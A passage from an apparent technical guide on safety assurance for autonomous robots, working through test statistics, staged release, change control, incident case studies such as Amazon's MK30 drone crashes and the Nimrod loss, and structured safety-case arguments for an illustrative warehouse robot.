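Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough, but with only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

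The next table applies the formula to the warehouse robot's limit of 10^-6 collisions per hour, with a goal of 10^-8.

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Hours needed without a collision | Time for 20 robots running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 30 years |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 17 years |
| 90% | 750,000 | 4.3 years |
| 94% | 190,000 | 1.1 years |

If the assessor started with 95% confidence, the robot would need no testing, because that is already the required confidence. The method is sound, but when the prior is this high, the conclusion depends mostly on it, so an assessor should examine the prior at least as closely as the test results. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be as good as expected. That might justify 90%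 for a small stop channel, but the same figure would be hard to justify for a learned policy.

Simulated tests can also raise the prior confidence, but only as far as the assessor has reason to trust the simulator. Trust based on 300 clean pairs cannot support a failure-rate goal of 10^-8.

The method has other limits:

- It never supports a claim better than the engineering goal.
- One failure can be very costly. In one example with 90% prior confidence, a car with a single death on its record needs 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as in a Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely.
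- Evidence from an old version of the software carries over only partly. After 69 million clean miles, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs 19 million more. One who is only 80% sure needs 170 million.
- The logs must record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that data without this detail can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A warehouse log that lists "detector error" should distinguish a missed worker from a needless stop.

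Doubts about whether the tests are independent matter more for complex systems than for simple ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. Further clean tests cannot reduce confidence in that system, however many it has already passed. But if nobody can believe that the software is free of faults, a very long clean record may eventually reduce confidence in it, because the record can also suggest that the tests were too much alike. This is another reason to keep the safety channel small.

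### Lower speed and force

The manufacturer could also make collisions less harmful, so that a higher collision rate would be acceptable. Suppose the robot drives at 0.3 metres per second, just under the chest limit calculated earlier, and only 1 contact in 1,000 injures someone. The robot could then touch someone in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and still keep injuries to 1 in 10 million encounters. Demonstrating that contact rate takes 30,000 encounters without contact, which a test site could complete in a few months.

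The manufacturer has to prove the figure of 1 in 1,000 separately. Force-gauge measurements and a speed limiter that the policy cannot override can support much of it. But as with two layers of protection, the figure has to hold for the people the robot hits. A worker kneeling between a pallet and a rack is hard for the robot to detect and cannot move backwards, and the speed limit for a trapped person was 0.16 metres per second.

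The claim also changes from not striking people to not injuring them. At the permitted rate, a fleet of 500 robots would bump into about 2,000 people a year, and the workers may not accept that even if almost no one is hurt. Each robot would also take 100 seconds instead of 20 to drive along a 30-metre aisle.

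## Physical tests, staged release and software updates

The calculations for the illustrative warehouse robot assume a braking rate, a reaction time and a contact force, and the manufacturer has to measure all three on the finished robot. The manufacturer should then let the robot near people in stages, because no test hall contains everything found in a warehouse.

### What to measure on the robot

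The testers measure stopping distance from full speed, with no load and with the full 15 kilograms, on the warehouse's own floor. They repeat the test with brakes and tyres as worn as the maintenance manual permits. If wear lowers the braking rate from 3 to 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot travels 7.5 centimetres further and takes a tenth of a second longer to stop, during which the worker walks another 16 centimetres. The required separation then rises from 2.0 to more than 2.2 metres, so the manufacturer must either use the larger figure from the start or replace the brakes sooner.

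To measure contact force, testers drive the robot into a gauge with a spring as stiff as the body part it represents and a pad in place of skin. A pressure-sensing film shows whether an edge concentrates the force. The reading also depends on how the gauge is mounted. A gauge bolted to a rack represents a trapped worker, and when the loaded robot hits it at 0.32 metres per second, the gauge reads about 550 newtons. On a 40-kilogram trolley that can roll backwards, it reads about 280 newtons in the same collision. The arm needs tests in several positions because the mass behind the gripper changes as the arm stretches and folds.

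To test sensor faults, the team can unplug the scanner, smear dust on a lens or misalign a camera, then check that the robot stops in time. A camera that keeps sending its last good picture is harder to catch, because a frozen image of an empty aisle looks normal. Farrell and colleagues describe tests with deliberately introduced faults on a robot arm for capturing space debris. Monitors detected the faults, but the physical tests also revealed hardware limits affecting requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

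Engineers need to test timing on the final computer, with all its software running, after it has worked for hours in a warm building. Suppose the processor slows down as it heats up and takes 110 milliseconds per image, while the cameras deliver one every 100 milliseconds. If the software processes every image in order, then after a minute the robot will be acting on an image more than five seconds old. A ten-second test would show a delay of about one second, and an average over many short tests would hide the problem.

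A robot that balances also needs fall tests. The testers can cut the power in mid-stride, with the safety rope slack, and record how far the robot's body and load reach. They should also examine the battery and wiring. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and sprayed sparks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found plenty of research on physical safety, including control methods that cope with falls, but also that safety standards lag behind the technology.

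### Between simulation and the site

Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run the robot's real computer in simulated surroundings, come between pure simulation and site trials. The team can also connect the real safety controller and a real brake on a test bench. The team can then briefly cut the power, drop messages or restart the computer while the simulated robot is moving, and repeat these faults all night without putting anyone at risk.

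The simulated tests cannot show how well the tyres grip the floor or how dust affects the lens, so the robot still needs a physical test with a moving dummy in a test hall before it goes to a warehouse.

### Using three methods to correct one another

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a simplified model, but the model leaves out most of the physics. Simulators include more physics but sample fewer of the possible runs. Physical tests are fully realistic but few. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used each method to find mistakes in the other two, an approach they call corroboration. Farrell and colleagues include this work among the case studies in their June 2026 report.

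The robot, BERT 2, had to hand an object to a person as part of a shared table-assembly task. It was supposed to let go only when its sensors showed that the person was looking the right way, had a hand in the right place and was pulling on the object. The target success rate was 95%, with 60% as the minimum for research.

| Step | Success rate | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% | The model assumed that the robot never dropped the object |
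| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% | The simulated robot often dropped it |
| 100 grasps by the real robot alone | 97% | The simulated grip was unrealistically poor |
| 100 handovers to ten volunteers | 88% | The sensors missed the person's pull seven times and the hand's position three times |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% | The control program crashed once |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% | A sensor's failure had to last for the whole handover |

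The last correction matters for any robot with a trained detector. When the researchers entered the measured sensor failure rates into the formal model, the predicted success rate stayed near 100%, because the modelled robot could keep checking until a reading came out right. In the real handovers, a failed reading usually meant a failed handover. The first model had wrongly treated repeated readings as independent, which is the same mistake as assuming that a detector's misses in successive images are independent.

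The final agreement at 88% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tuned both models with results from the same 100 handovers. A sample of that size is also compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. If those handovers were unusually easy, all three figures are too high. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience with robots, and everyone practised until they succeeded three times in a row. A proper check would have used a new group of volunteers.

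The researchers learned more from the disagreements. The crash occurred once in 500 simulated runs, and 100 physical tests would have an 82% chance of missing a fault that rare. Webster and colleagues concede that the simulation's computing load may have caused the crash. A hardware-in-the-loop test on the robot's own computer would be a good way to check.

Webster and colleagues did not repeat the cycle of corrections for the other requirements, several of which concerned safety. The real robot broke a speed limit in 20 of 98 tests and the simulated one in 63 of 500, but the formal model did not include speed. Another rule limited the robot's hand to 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of a person. The simulated robot never came that close, so its 500 runs provided no evidence about the rule. According to its own sensors, the real robot obeyed the rule in all 90 tests that covered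 it. They recommend independent sensing for real validation, since a robot that misjudges its own speed will also misreport it.

Farrell and colleagues describe extending corroboration beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. They also ask whether anyone can calculate an overall level of confidence from a proof, a simulation and a set of experiments, or even be sure that all three concern the same property.

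### A drone in a mine

The mining project got less far with corroboration. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a drone that surveys newly blasted tunnels. If the drone loses radio contact, it has to fly home by itself, because a crash could damage its battery and ignite methane or coal dust. The first version recorded the pilot's commands and flew them in reverse.

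Simulation exposed a logic error that kept the drone from reversing the commands. It also showed the drone drifting off course, which strengthened the case for navigating by markers on the tunnel roof. As evidence of safety, however, the simulation had serious gaps:

- It did not detect collisions with the tunnel walls, although flying into a surface was the hazard that concerned the team most.
- Three of the five main safety requirements, including the one for avoiding obstacles, did not appear in it because the control model did not implement them yet.
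- The runs were not repeatable.
- No quality assurance was available for the simulation tools.

Physical tests could not fill these gaps. Long trials would have disrupted work in the mine and worn out the drone, and the team's test space had none of the mine's harsh conditions. Dust in the rotors can make the drone drift, so the tests left out a condition that could make the design fail. Ryan and colleagues conclude that their simulations were useful early on but might provide only limited assurance for a mature drone. Farrell and colleagues say stronger evidence is still needed for harsh underground conditions.

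### Releasing the robot in stages

The manufacturer of the illustrative robot could release it in four stages. The conditions for each stage are invented, but the team should write down its own before the first stage begins, when nobody is yet under pressure to meet a delivery date.

| Stage | Entry condition | Stop condition | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority to act: a person drives, while the policy and safety channel only record what they would have done | The robot has passed its hardware and hardware-in-the-loop tests | The channel would have missed a worker or braked too late | Every encounter, filmed by separate ceiling cameras |
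| Guarded operation: the robot drives itself in a closed aisle with moving dummies | The team has explained and fixed every miss | The robot hits a dummy, or opening the gate does not cut the power | Stopping distances, smallest gaps, needless stops |
| Restricted speed and hours: the robot works among trained staff on the day shift, at 0.3 m/s, or 0.15 m/s beside racks | Measured contact forces are within the limits at these speeds | The robot touches anyone unexpectedly, or neither sensor detects a worker | Encounters per hour, workers whom the scanner cannot detect, near misses |
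| Wider use: full speed and all shifts, then other sites | The measured assumptions match the safety case, and a named person has approved the change | Anyone is injured, or the safety channel fails on any robot of the same version | Fleet hours, encounters, brake wear, near misses |

Running a policy without letting it control the vehicle is safe, but it doesn't test how the policy handles the results of its own choices. If the policy would have turned left and the driver turns right, there is no record of what the policy would have done after the left turn.

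Guards have to protect people who think they know what the robot will do. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in the public register of robot incidents The Machine Record, summarises a 2018 death. A worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, asked the operator to restart the machines and watched two complete cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered the cell and a robot struck them. A gate that cuts the power whenever someone enters also has to work during troubleshooting.

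In the restricted stage, a supervisor can carry a stop button, like the pendant Koetsier describes for Agility Robotics' Digit 5. If the supervisor takes one second to notice a danger and press the button, the robot travels 30 centimetres at the restricted speed but 1.5 metres at full speed. The button is therefore useful extra protection in this stage, but much less useful afterwards.

A staged release tests the assumptions behind a failure rate much better than it tests the rate itself. If two robots each spend 60 eight-hour days in the restricted stage, they have about 9,600 encounters in 960 hours. If they missed no one, that would only show that they miss fewer than about 1 in 3,200, far short of the required 1 in 10 million. But the manufacturer would expect about 96 of the encounters to be with workers whom the scanner cannot detect, which is enough to check the assumed share of 1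 in 100 to within about a fifth.

Those assumptions may not hold at higher speeds. Workers who have learned that they can step in front of a slow robot may keep doing so when it moves five times as fast. The manufacturer should raise the speed gradually and count the encounters again after each increase.

### What fleet hours can show

Agility's humanoids have much more experience than that. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The Robot Report attributes the hours to work at nine customer facilities and says the robot has demonstrated safe and reliable operation.

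Even if nobody was injured in those 65,000 hours, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3 / 65,000, or 4.6 × 10^-5 injuries per hour, which is about one injury every 22,000 hours. This bound is 46 times the illustrative robot's limit for collisions.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the robots worked. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Agility says they operated inside safeguarded workcells that separated them from employees. Their clean record is therefore not evidence of how well they would avoid people. The new Digit 5 also has redesigned legs, so Agility would have to show that fall data from earlier models still applies.

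Operating robots behind barriers can still provide information about failures that don't need a person nearby, such as falls, dropped loads and software crashes. In a hypothetical fleet with 13 falls in 65,000 hours, 500 robots working 20 hours a day would have an average of two falls a day. For a company that wants to remove the barriers, a published fall rate would be better evidence than a count of injuries in places where the robots could hardly reach anyone.

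A fleet of that size would also pass 3 million hours in ten months. If its true injury rate were 10^-6 per hour, about three people would be hurt in that time. Fleet experience can confirm a safety case, but the manufacturer cannot use it to justify exposing people to the robots in the first place, because it comes from that exposure.

### What survives a change

Stanford Law School recommends regression testing, renewed validation and a documented decision after every material change to a robot's model, hardware or surroundings. Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. The team should compare the results scenario by scenario, because a retrained model can improve on average but start missing kneeling workers.

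How much evidence survives depends on what each item assumed. For the illustrative robot, the division might look like this.

| Change | Evidence that survives | What the team must rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the learned policy | Braking and contact-force tests, if the speed and force caps are unchanged; tests of the separate safety channel | Simulated scenarios, paired trials of the policy, timing, encounters per hour |
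| Weights of the person detector | Braking, contact force and scanner tests | Detection tests on unseen real images, the comparison of real and synthetic images, timing |
| Camera or scanner | Braking and contact-force tests | Detection range, position error, delay and sensor faults; the simulator's sensor model and its paired trials |
| Site | Tests of individual parts within the same limits | Braking on the new floor, lighting, clothing, encounter logs, and a period without authority to act |

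A new policy can undermine the safety case even if the robot has a separate safety channel. For example, if the new policy takes shortcuts through busy aisles, the robot may exceed its limit of 10 encounters an hour, so the team has to count encounters again.

Change control has to cover settings as well as models. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes a May 2019 accident involving an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless truck. Someone had changed its software to treat an area it used to avoid as free. The truck put down a pallet of tiles there and pinned a worker who was labelling pallets. A colleague pressed an emergency stop, but it failed. A simulated run on the new map, with a worker in the area, could have shown the truck entering it, but only a test on the real truck could have revealed the faulty stop button.

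### Learning from near misses

The team can learn from near misses where its scenarios or its simulator are wrong before anyone gets hurt. To investigate one, the team needs the sensor readings, the software versions, the policy's proposed action, the safety channel's decision and the motor commands, all of which Stanford Law School recommends recording. It also needs footage from separate cameras to catch near misses the robot did not detect.

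The team can then rebuild the event in simulation and see whether the near miss happens again.

1. If it does, the simulator was adequate and the scenario was missing. The team adds it, varies the details and asks why the hazard analysis left it out.
2. If it does not, the simulator lacks something. The team finds the missing effect, corrects it and repeats the paired trials. Earlier simulated passes that could have depended on the error no longer count.
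3. In both cases, the team checks whether such events are more common than the safety case assumed.

Webster and colleagues' corrections show what the second step can involve. Their simulated person always pulled on the object with at least 5 newtons, but some volunteers pulled more gently and the robot did not detect it. The researchers lowered the minimum to 1 newton by trial and error until the simulated failure rate roughly matched the real one. This made the simulator more realistic, but a manufacturer that tunes its simulator this way should set aside some near misses to test it.

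### Two drones that cut their own power

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that one drone cut power to its six propellers 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground, and the other did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. Faulty laser sensor readings had led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground.

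The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the loss of power to a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the board's record. The trigger for the wrong reading is less clear. Claims Journal reported from NTSB documents that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the final report found no rain in the area that day.

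Simulation could have shown half of the problem. A tester could have set the reported altitude to zero while a simulated drone was flying at 200 feet, and watched the software turn off the propellers. The tester would not have needed to model rain or lasers, only to think of checking what happens when the altitude is wrong.

Predicting that the update would cause wrong readings is much harder. The new version would have passed every test in a simulator that feeds the software the true altitude. Developers could have replayed recorded sensor data through the updated software, but only recordings that contained the trigger would have revealed the fault. The staged release worked, because the range flights revealed the fault before the update reached customers and without injuring anyone. The second crash also shows that a stop condition has to be applied to every machine with the same software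 within minutes.

An independent sensor might have prevented the crashes. According to Futurism's *Droning On*, Amazon's previous drone had two metal prongs underneath that pressed switches when it landed. Amazon disputes that keeping them would have prevented the crashes. An unpressed switch would have contradicted the laser reading, but it could have kept the propellers running only if the software required both sensors to detect a landing before stopping them.

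Amazon then found another weakness in the altitude sensors at a new site. FLYING reports that dust interfered with them in the Arizona desert, and that Amazon paused its commercial service in January 2025 to deal with the problem. A test programme in Oregon could easily have missed it.

NTSB (2025) describes another accident, during a February test in which staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended to avoid it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned take-off, began to oscillate and crashed. Many simulated tests end at the first collision, so they would have recorded the impact with the cart but missed the second take-off. Simulations of robots that work among people should continue after a collision, because a worker may then be on the floor beside the robot.

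## Assembling the argument and having it challenged

The manufacturer of the illustrative warehouse robot now has detection results, distance calculations, simulated encounters, paired trials and brake measurements. An assessor needs to see which part of the claim each one supports and how the claim would change if any were wrong. A well-organized case can still contain a bad argument, so people who did not write the case should challenge it before anyone relies on it.

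### Goal Structuring Notation

Authors usually set out such an argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In Hawkins's key, a goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how several smaller goals support a larger one. Context defines a term or states an assumption, and a solution refers to evidence. Another symbol marks a goal that still lacks support, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished argument for a finished one.

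Hawkins builds on a six-step method by Tim Kelly. The person writing the safety case states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, states what the strategy depends on, and breaks the claim into smaller ones. They repeat these five steps until a piece of evidence can support each remaining claim directly. The sixth step is to add that evidence.

Hawkins also recommends separating three kinds of argument that authors tend to mix. The risk argument contains only claims about how the system prevents harm, such as the robot's stopping distance. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the evidence, for instance that the testers had calibrated their instruments. The operational argument covers what users must do, such as replacing worn brakes. Markers in the diagram link the three, so a reader can follow the risk argument without reading through training records.

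### The warehouse robot's case

The illustrative robot's case fits into an indented list, in which G stands for goal, C for context, S for strategy and E for evidence.

- G1. The robot hits a person at most once in a million hours of operation.
  - C1. The operating domain limits speed, load, light, floor and people, and allows 10 encounters an hour.
  - C2. "The robot" means one hardware design with listed versions of every program and trained model.
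  - S1. Divide the limit by 10 encounters an hour, which gives 10^-7 misses per encounter, and share this among perception, decision and stopping.
    - G2. Perception: in at most 5 × 10^-8 of encounters, the sensors work but do not report the person in time.
      - G2.1. At most 1 encounter in 100 involves a worker whom the scanner cannot detect.
        - E1. Site logs, checked against separate ceiling cameras
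      - G2.2. The detector misses at most 1 in 200,000 of those workers.
        - E2. Detection tests on real and synthetic images (**testing cannot support this entry**)
    - G3. Decision: in at most 2 × 10^-8 of encounters, the safety channel receives a report but does not order a stop in time.
      - E3. An exhaustive check of the channel's rules
      - E4. Timing tests on the robot's own computer
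      - E5. One million simulated encounters, with paired trials to validate the simulator
    - G4. Stopping: in at most 3 × 10^-8 of encounters, a part fails or the robot needs more room than the engineers calculated.
      - E6. Failure rates of the scanner, safety computer and brakes
      - E7. Stopping distances with a full load and worn brakes on the warehouse floor
  - G5. The warehouse keeps within the operating domain.
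    - E8. Encounter counts, the light monitor and site rules

The three shares add up to 10^-7. The manufacturer can add them even if the failures have a common cause, because the chance that at least one occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

The safety case does not rely on the learned policy to avoid people, so the policy appears only among the software versions in C2. It can still affect G5 by taking busier routes.

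At 10 encounters an hour, the share for stopping allows 3 × 10^-7 failures per hour. This is within PL d, but PL d permits up to 10^-6, so the manufacturer needs the calculated failure rate as well as a supplier's certificate for PL d.

Tests alone could not support the share for decision, 2 × 10^-8, either, because they would need 150 million encounters without a failure. But the channel has few enough rules for a program to check every combination. The share then allows for anything the check left out, such as a timing fault, and its size is partly a judgement.

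The detector has no such alternative to testing, because it has no written rules to check. Cameras in the aisles would film a worker whom the scanner cannot detect about once every 10 hours, so filming the 600,000 encounters needed to support G2.2 would take 6 million hours. Staging the encounters at five minutes each would occupy one test site day and night for almost six years.

### Revising the claim or the design

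The manufacturer could weaken the claim to match the tests it can afford. With 6,000 such encounters and no misses, it could say that the detector misses at most 1 in 2,000. Because 1 encounter in 100 depends on the detector, the robot might then hit someone in 5 of every million encounters, or once every 20,000 hours. A fleet of 500 robots could hit 100 people a year, which no customer is likely to accept.

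It is better to make the detector matter less. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second scanner at chest height, and the warehouse software closes an aisle to the robot whenever someone takes a ladder into it. If only 1 encounter in 10,000 now involves a worker whom neither scanner can detect, the detector may miss 1 in 2,000 of them. The perception branch becomes:

- G2. Perception: in at most 5 × 10^-8 of encounters, the sensors work but do not report the person in time.
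  - G2.1. At most 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a worker whom neither scanner can detect.
    - E1. 30,000 filmed encounters without such a worker
  - G2.2. The detector misses at most 1 in 2,000 of those workers.
    - E2. 6,000 staged encounters without a miss

The staged tests take about three weeks of continuous work. The filming takes 3,000 robot hours, which ten robots can complete in 300 hours each. Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The revision has two drawbacks: the second scanner will also stop the robot for boxes that stick out of a shelf, and its faults count against the share allotted to stopping.

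NASA researchers know of little evidence that manufacturers can trust any proposed method of calculating a confidence level for the whole case from figures attached to each claim. Instead of calculating one, the manufacturer should state which evidence is statistical and which is judgement.

### Published methods

The University of York's method for whole systems, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), requires an argument that the system stays sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context, as *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* explains (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The warehouse case does not meet this requirement. It includes the assumption that no forklift enters the robot's aisle, but has no goal for what happens if one does. The manufacturer could add a goal that the robot detects the forklift and pulls into a bay,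 or show that stopping in the aisle is safe enough.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places SACE in a larger structure. AMLAS, the York method for trained components, supports SACE, and a separate module covers any general-purpose model in the system. An ethical argument sits above them and includes the claim that no group bears risk without benefit. It is fair to challenge a warehouse on this claim if the owner gains the productivity while the pickers share the aisles with the robots. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning such principles into requirements.

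*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers more detailed help with individual steps. The templates, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which limits authors to five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with a precise one. Each step needs a side claim to justify it. In the warehouse case, strategy S1 would need a side claim that every collision results from a failure of perception, decision or stopping. An assessor might object that a worker can also walk into a robot that has already stopped, so the author has to decide whether that counts as a hit.

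Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a safety monitor divides its checks among three guards, which monitor the surroundings, the health of the equipment and the robot's behaviour. Another template covers changes after release. Both are meant to support an author's own reasoning, so a completed template can still contain an unsound argument.

Lee and colleagues cover a wider range of AI systems. They classify claims, arguments and types of evidence, then combine them into reusable patterns. One pattern is for tasks that have no agreed correct answer. The safety case's author uses it to argue that the AI adds little or no risk compared with what it replaces. For the warehouse robot, the author might compare it with workers pushing trolleys. The manufacturer would need injury records from similar aisles, and even a good result would not establish a rate of 10^-6. Lee and colleagues' worked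 example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it offers no guidance on sensors or brakes.

SACE is the best starting point for this robot, because the danger comes from the whole machine and its surroundings. AMLAS suits the detector, and the Dstl templates suit the safety channel. None of these methods specifies how much evidence is enough. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence that safety cases work is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

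### How Waymo approves a release

Self-driving car companies have published more about how they reach a decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how their employer, Waymo, decides whether to release a new version of its driving system. Reviewers apply twelve criteria, five of which have close counterparts in the warehouse.

| Waymo's criterion | What the reviewers examine | Counterpart for the warehouse robot |
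|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model of how an attentive driver would respond | Workers who step into the robot's path |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Collisions per million hours |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Needless stops |
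| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Trapped workers, and encounters of a new kind |
| Field safety | New risks in operation, with the option of suspending the service | Near misses and stop conditions |

The other criteria include cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and the handling of known software bugs. Waymo sets its targets before each review. The owner of each method reports on the new version, a steering committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. They do not use a formula to combine the criteria, but a single event has been enough to block a release.

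The board also decides how to release the new version. It can cap the fleet's mileage, leave out a city or a type of weather, and introduce the software to a few cars at a time. A robot maker could do the same, for instance by approving a new detector for 20 robots in one well-lit warehouse.

The human benchmark is harder to copy. Waymo can compare its cars with millions of human drivers, but nobody keeps similar records for people carrying goods along warehouse aisles. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can see how Waymo decides but not how strict its criteria are. Aurora and Gatik, two developers of self-driving trucks, have published their own frameworks, and Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness.

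### What robot makers disclose

Robot companies have published descriptions of their protective designs. Agility Robotics, for example, has explained the controllers and stops on Digit, and NVIDIA has released its camera-based safety design as open source. However, NVIDIA supplies its application note on using the Halos platform for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement. A buyer can learn from the public descriptions what protection a robot has, but not how often that protection fails.

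*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* sets a useful example by stating the limits of its argument. In this feasibility study, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) connected a humanoid to a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller outside the robot. They could calculate the reliability of these external parts with established methods. But the reaction they could certify is cutting the power, which a balancing robot cannot use. The humanoid's own computer was not safety-rated either, so they declined to claim PL e or SIL 3 for the whole system.

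*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests a "policy card" listing the robots, sensors, hazards and failures that developers covered when they trained and tested a policy. If a maker published such a card, a warehouse owner could check, without seeing the maker's code, whether anyone had tested the robot around ladders.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nancy Leveson and other critics argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to overlook evidence against what one already believes. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft shows how this can happen.

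The aircraft caught fire in mid-air on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case the year before, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, which describes what went wrong:

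- Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.
- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that caused the fire, and did not tell its customer how many remained.
- The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.
- QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed. He also warns that GSN can become a "self-fulfilling" exercise and recalls diagrams several yards long. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wants them shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases".

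The fatal hazard was on the list, so anyone who had read the open entries and insisted on an answer could have found it. This suggests that the fault lay more in how people treated the gaps than in the method. But the critics' objection is reasonable, because people who already believe a system is safe have little reason to read those entries. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a case free of it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

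The warehouse team faced the same temptation when testing could not support its original claim about the detector. With a delivery date approaching, someone might have deleted the warning and written that the robot had passed one million simulated encounters.

### Five defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion does not follow even if the evidence is sound.

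The table applies them to the claim that the robot passed one million simulated encounters, which is evidence E5 for the share for decision.

| Defeater | Type | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Some runs were collisions, because the pass rule checked the robot's body but not its load | Rebutting | A second program rescores every run with the arm and load included, and people watch the 1,000 closest passes |
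| The simulated brakes are better than the real ones | Undermining | Paired trials at full speed and load, with worn brakes, that played no part in tuning the simulator |
| The team tested many versions and reported only the one that passed | Undermining | An automatic log of every run, including crashes, and a pass rule dated before the first run |
| The tests leave out situations that occur in the warehouse, such as workers approaching from both ends of an aisle | Undercutting | A comparison with encounters filmed by ceiling cameras, and an estimate of how many kinds are still missing |
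| A million passes are too few, because the failure rate could still be 3 in a million, 150 times the share for decision | Undercutting | The exhaustive check of the rules, with the simulated encounters serving only as a search for mistakes |

Given the last answer, the million encounters can still expose a faulty rule, but they no longer support a failure rate. The wording should also say that the simulated robot passed.

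Teams often record such doubts poorly, if at all. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record of who raised a doubt, what prompted it, which part of the system it affects, why it matters and how the team answered it. A card for the second defeater might note that a test engineer raised it after measuring worn brakes, and that the robot could need more than 20 centimetres of extra separation. It would list the paired trials the team used to answer the doubt, record that none took place on a wet floor, and require the team to reopen the question if it changes the tyres.

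The cards also preserve objections that the team rejected, so a later reviewer can judge whether the team rejected them too easily. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format in two case studies but have not yet studied how well it works for other users. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using defeaters to counter confirmation bias on real systems.

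A team can still fill a table with only the doubts it knows how to answer. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a stronger exercise, the countercase, in which someone argues for the opposite of the top claim. For the warehouse robot, one engineer would spend a week building the best case that it will hit someone more than once in a million hours. That engineer would probably start with workers neither scanner can detect.

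### Independent reviewers and predictions

*Assurance 2.0* describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they usually arrive near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Hawkins therefore has the author look for challenges to each level of the argument before developing the next, and adds independent review at several points. A reviewer who saw the perception branch of the warehouse robot's safety case early would have asked for the second scanner before the manufacturer built the robot.

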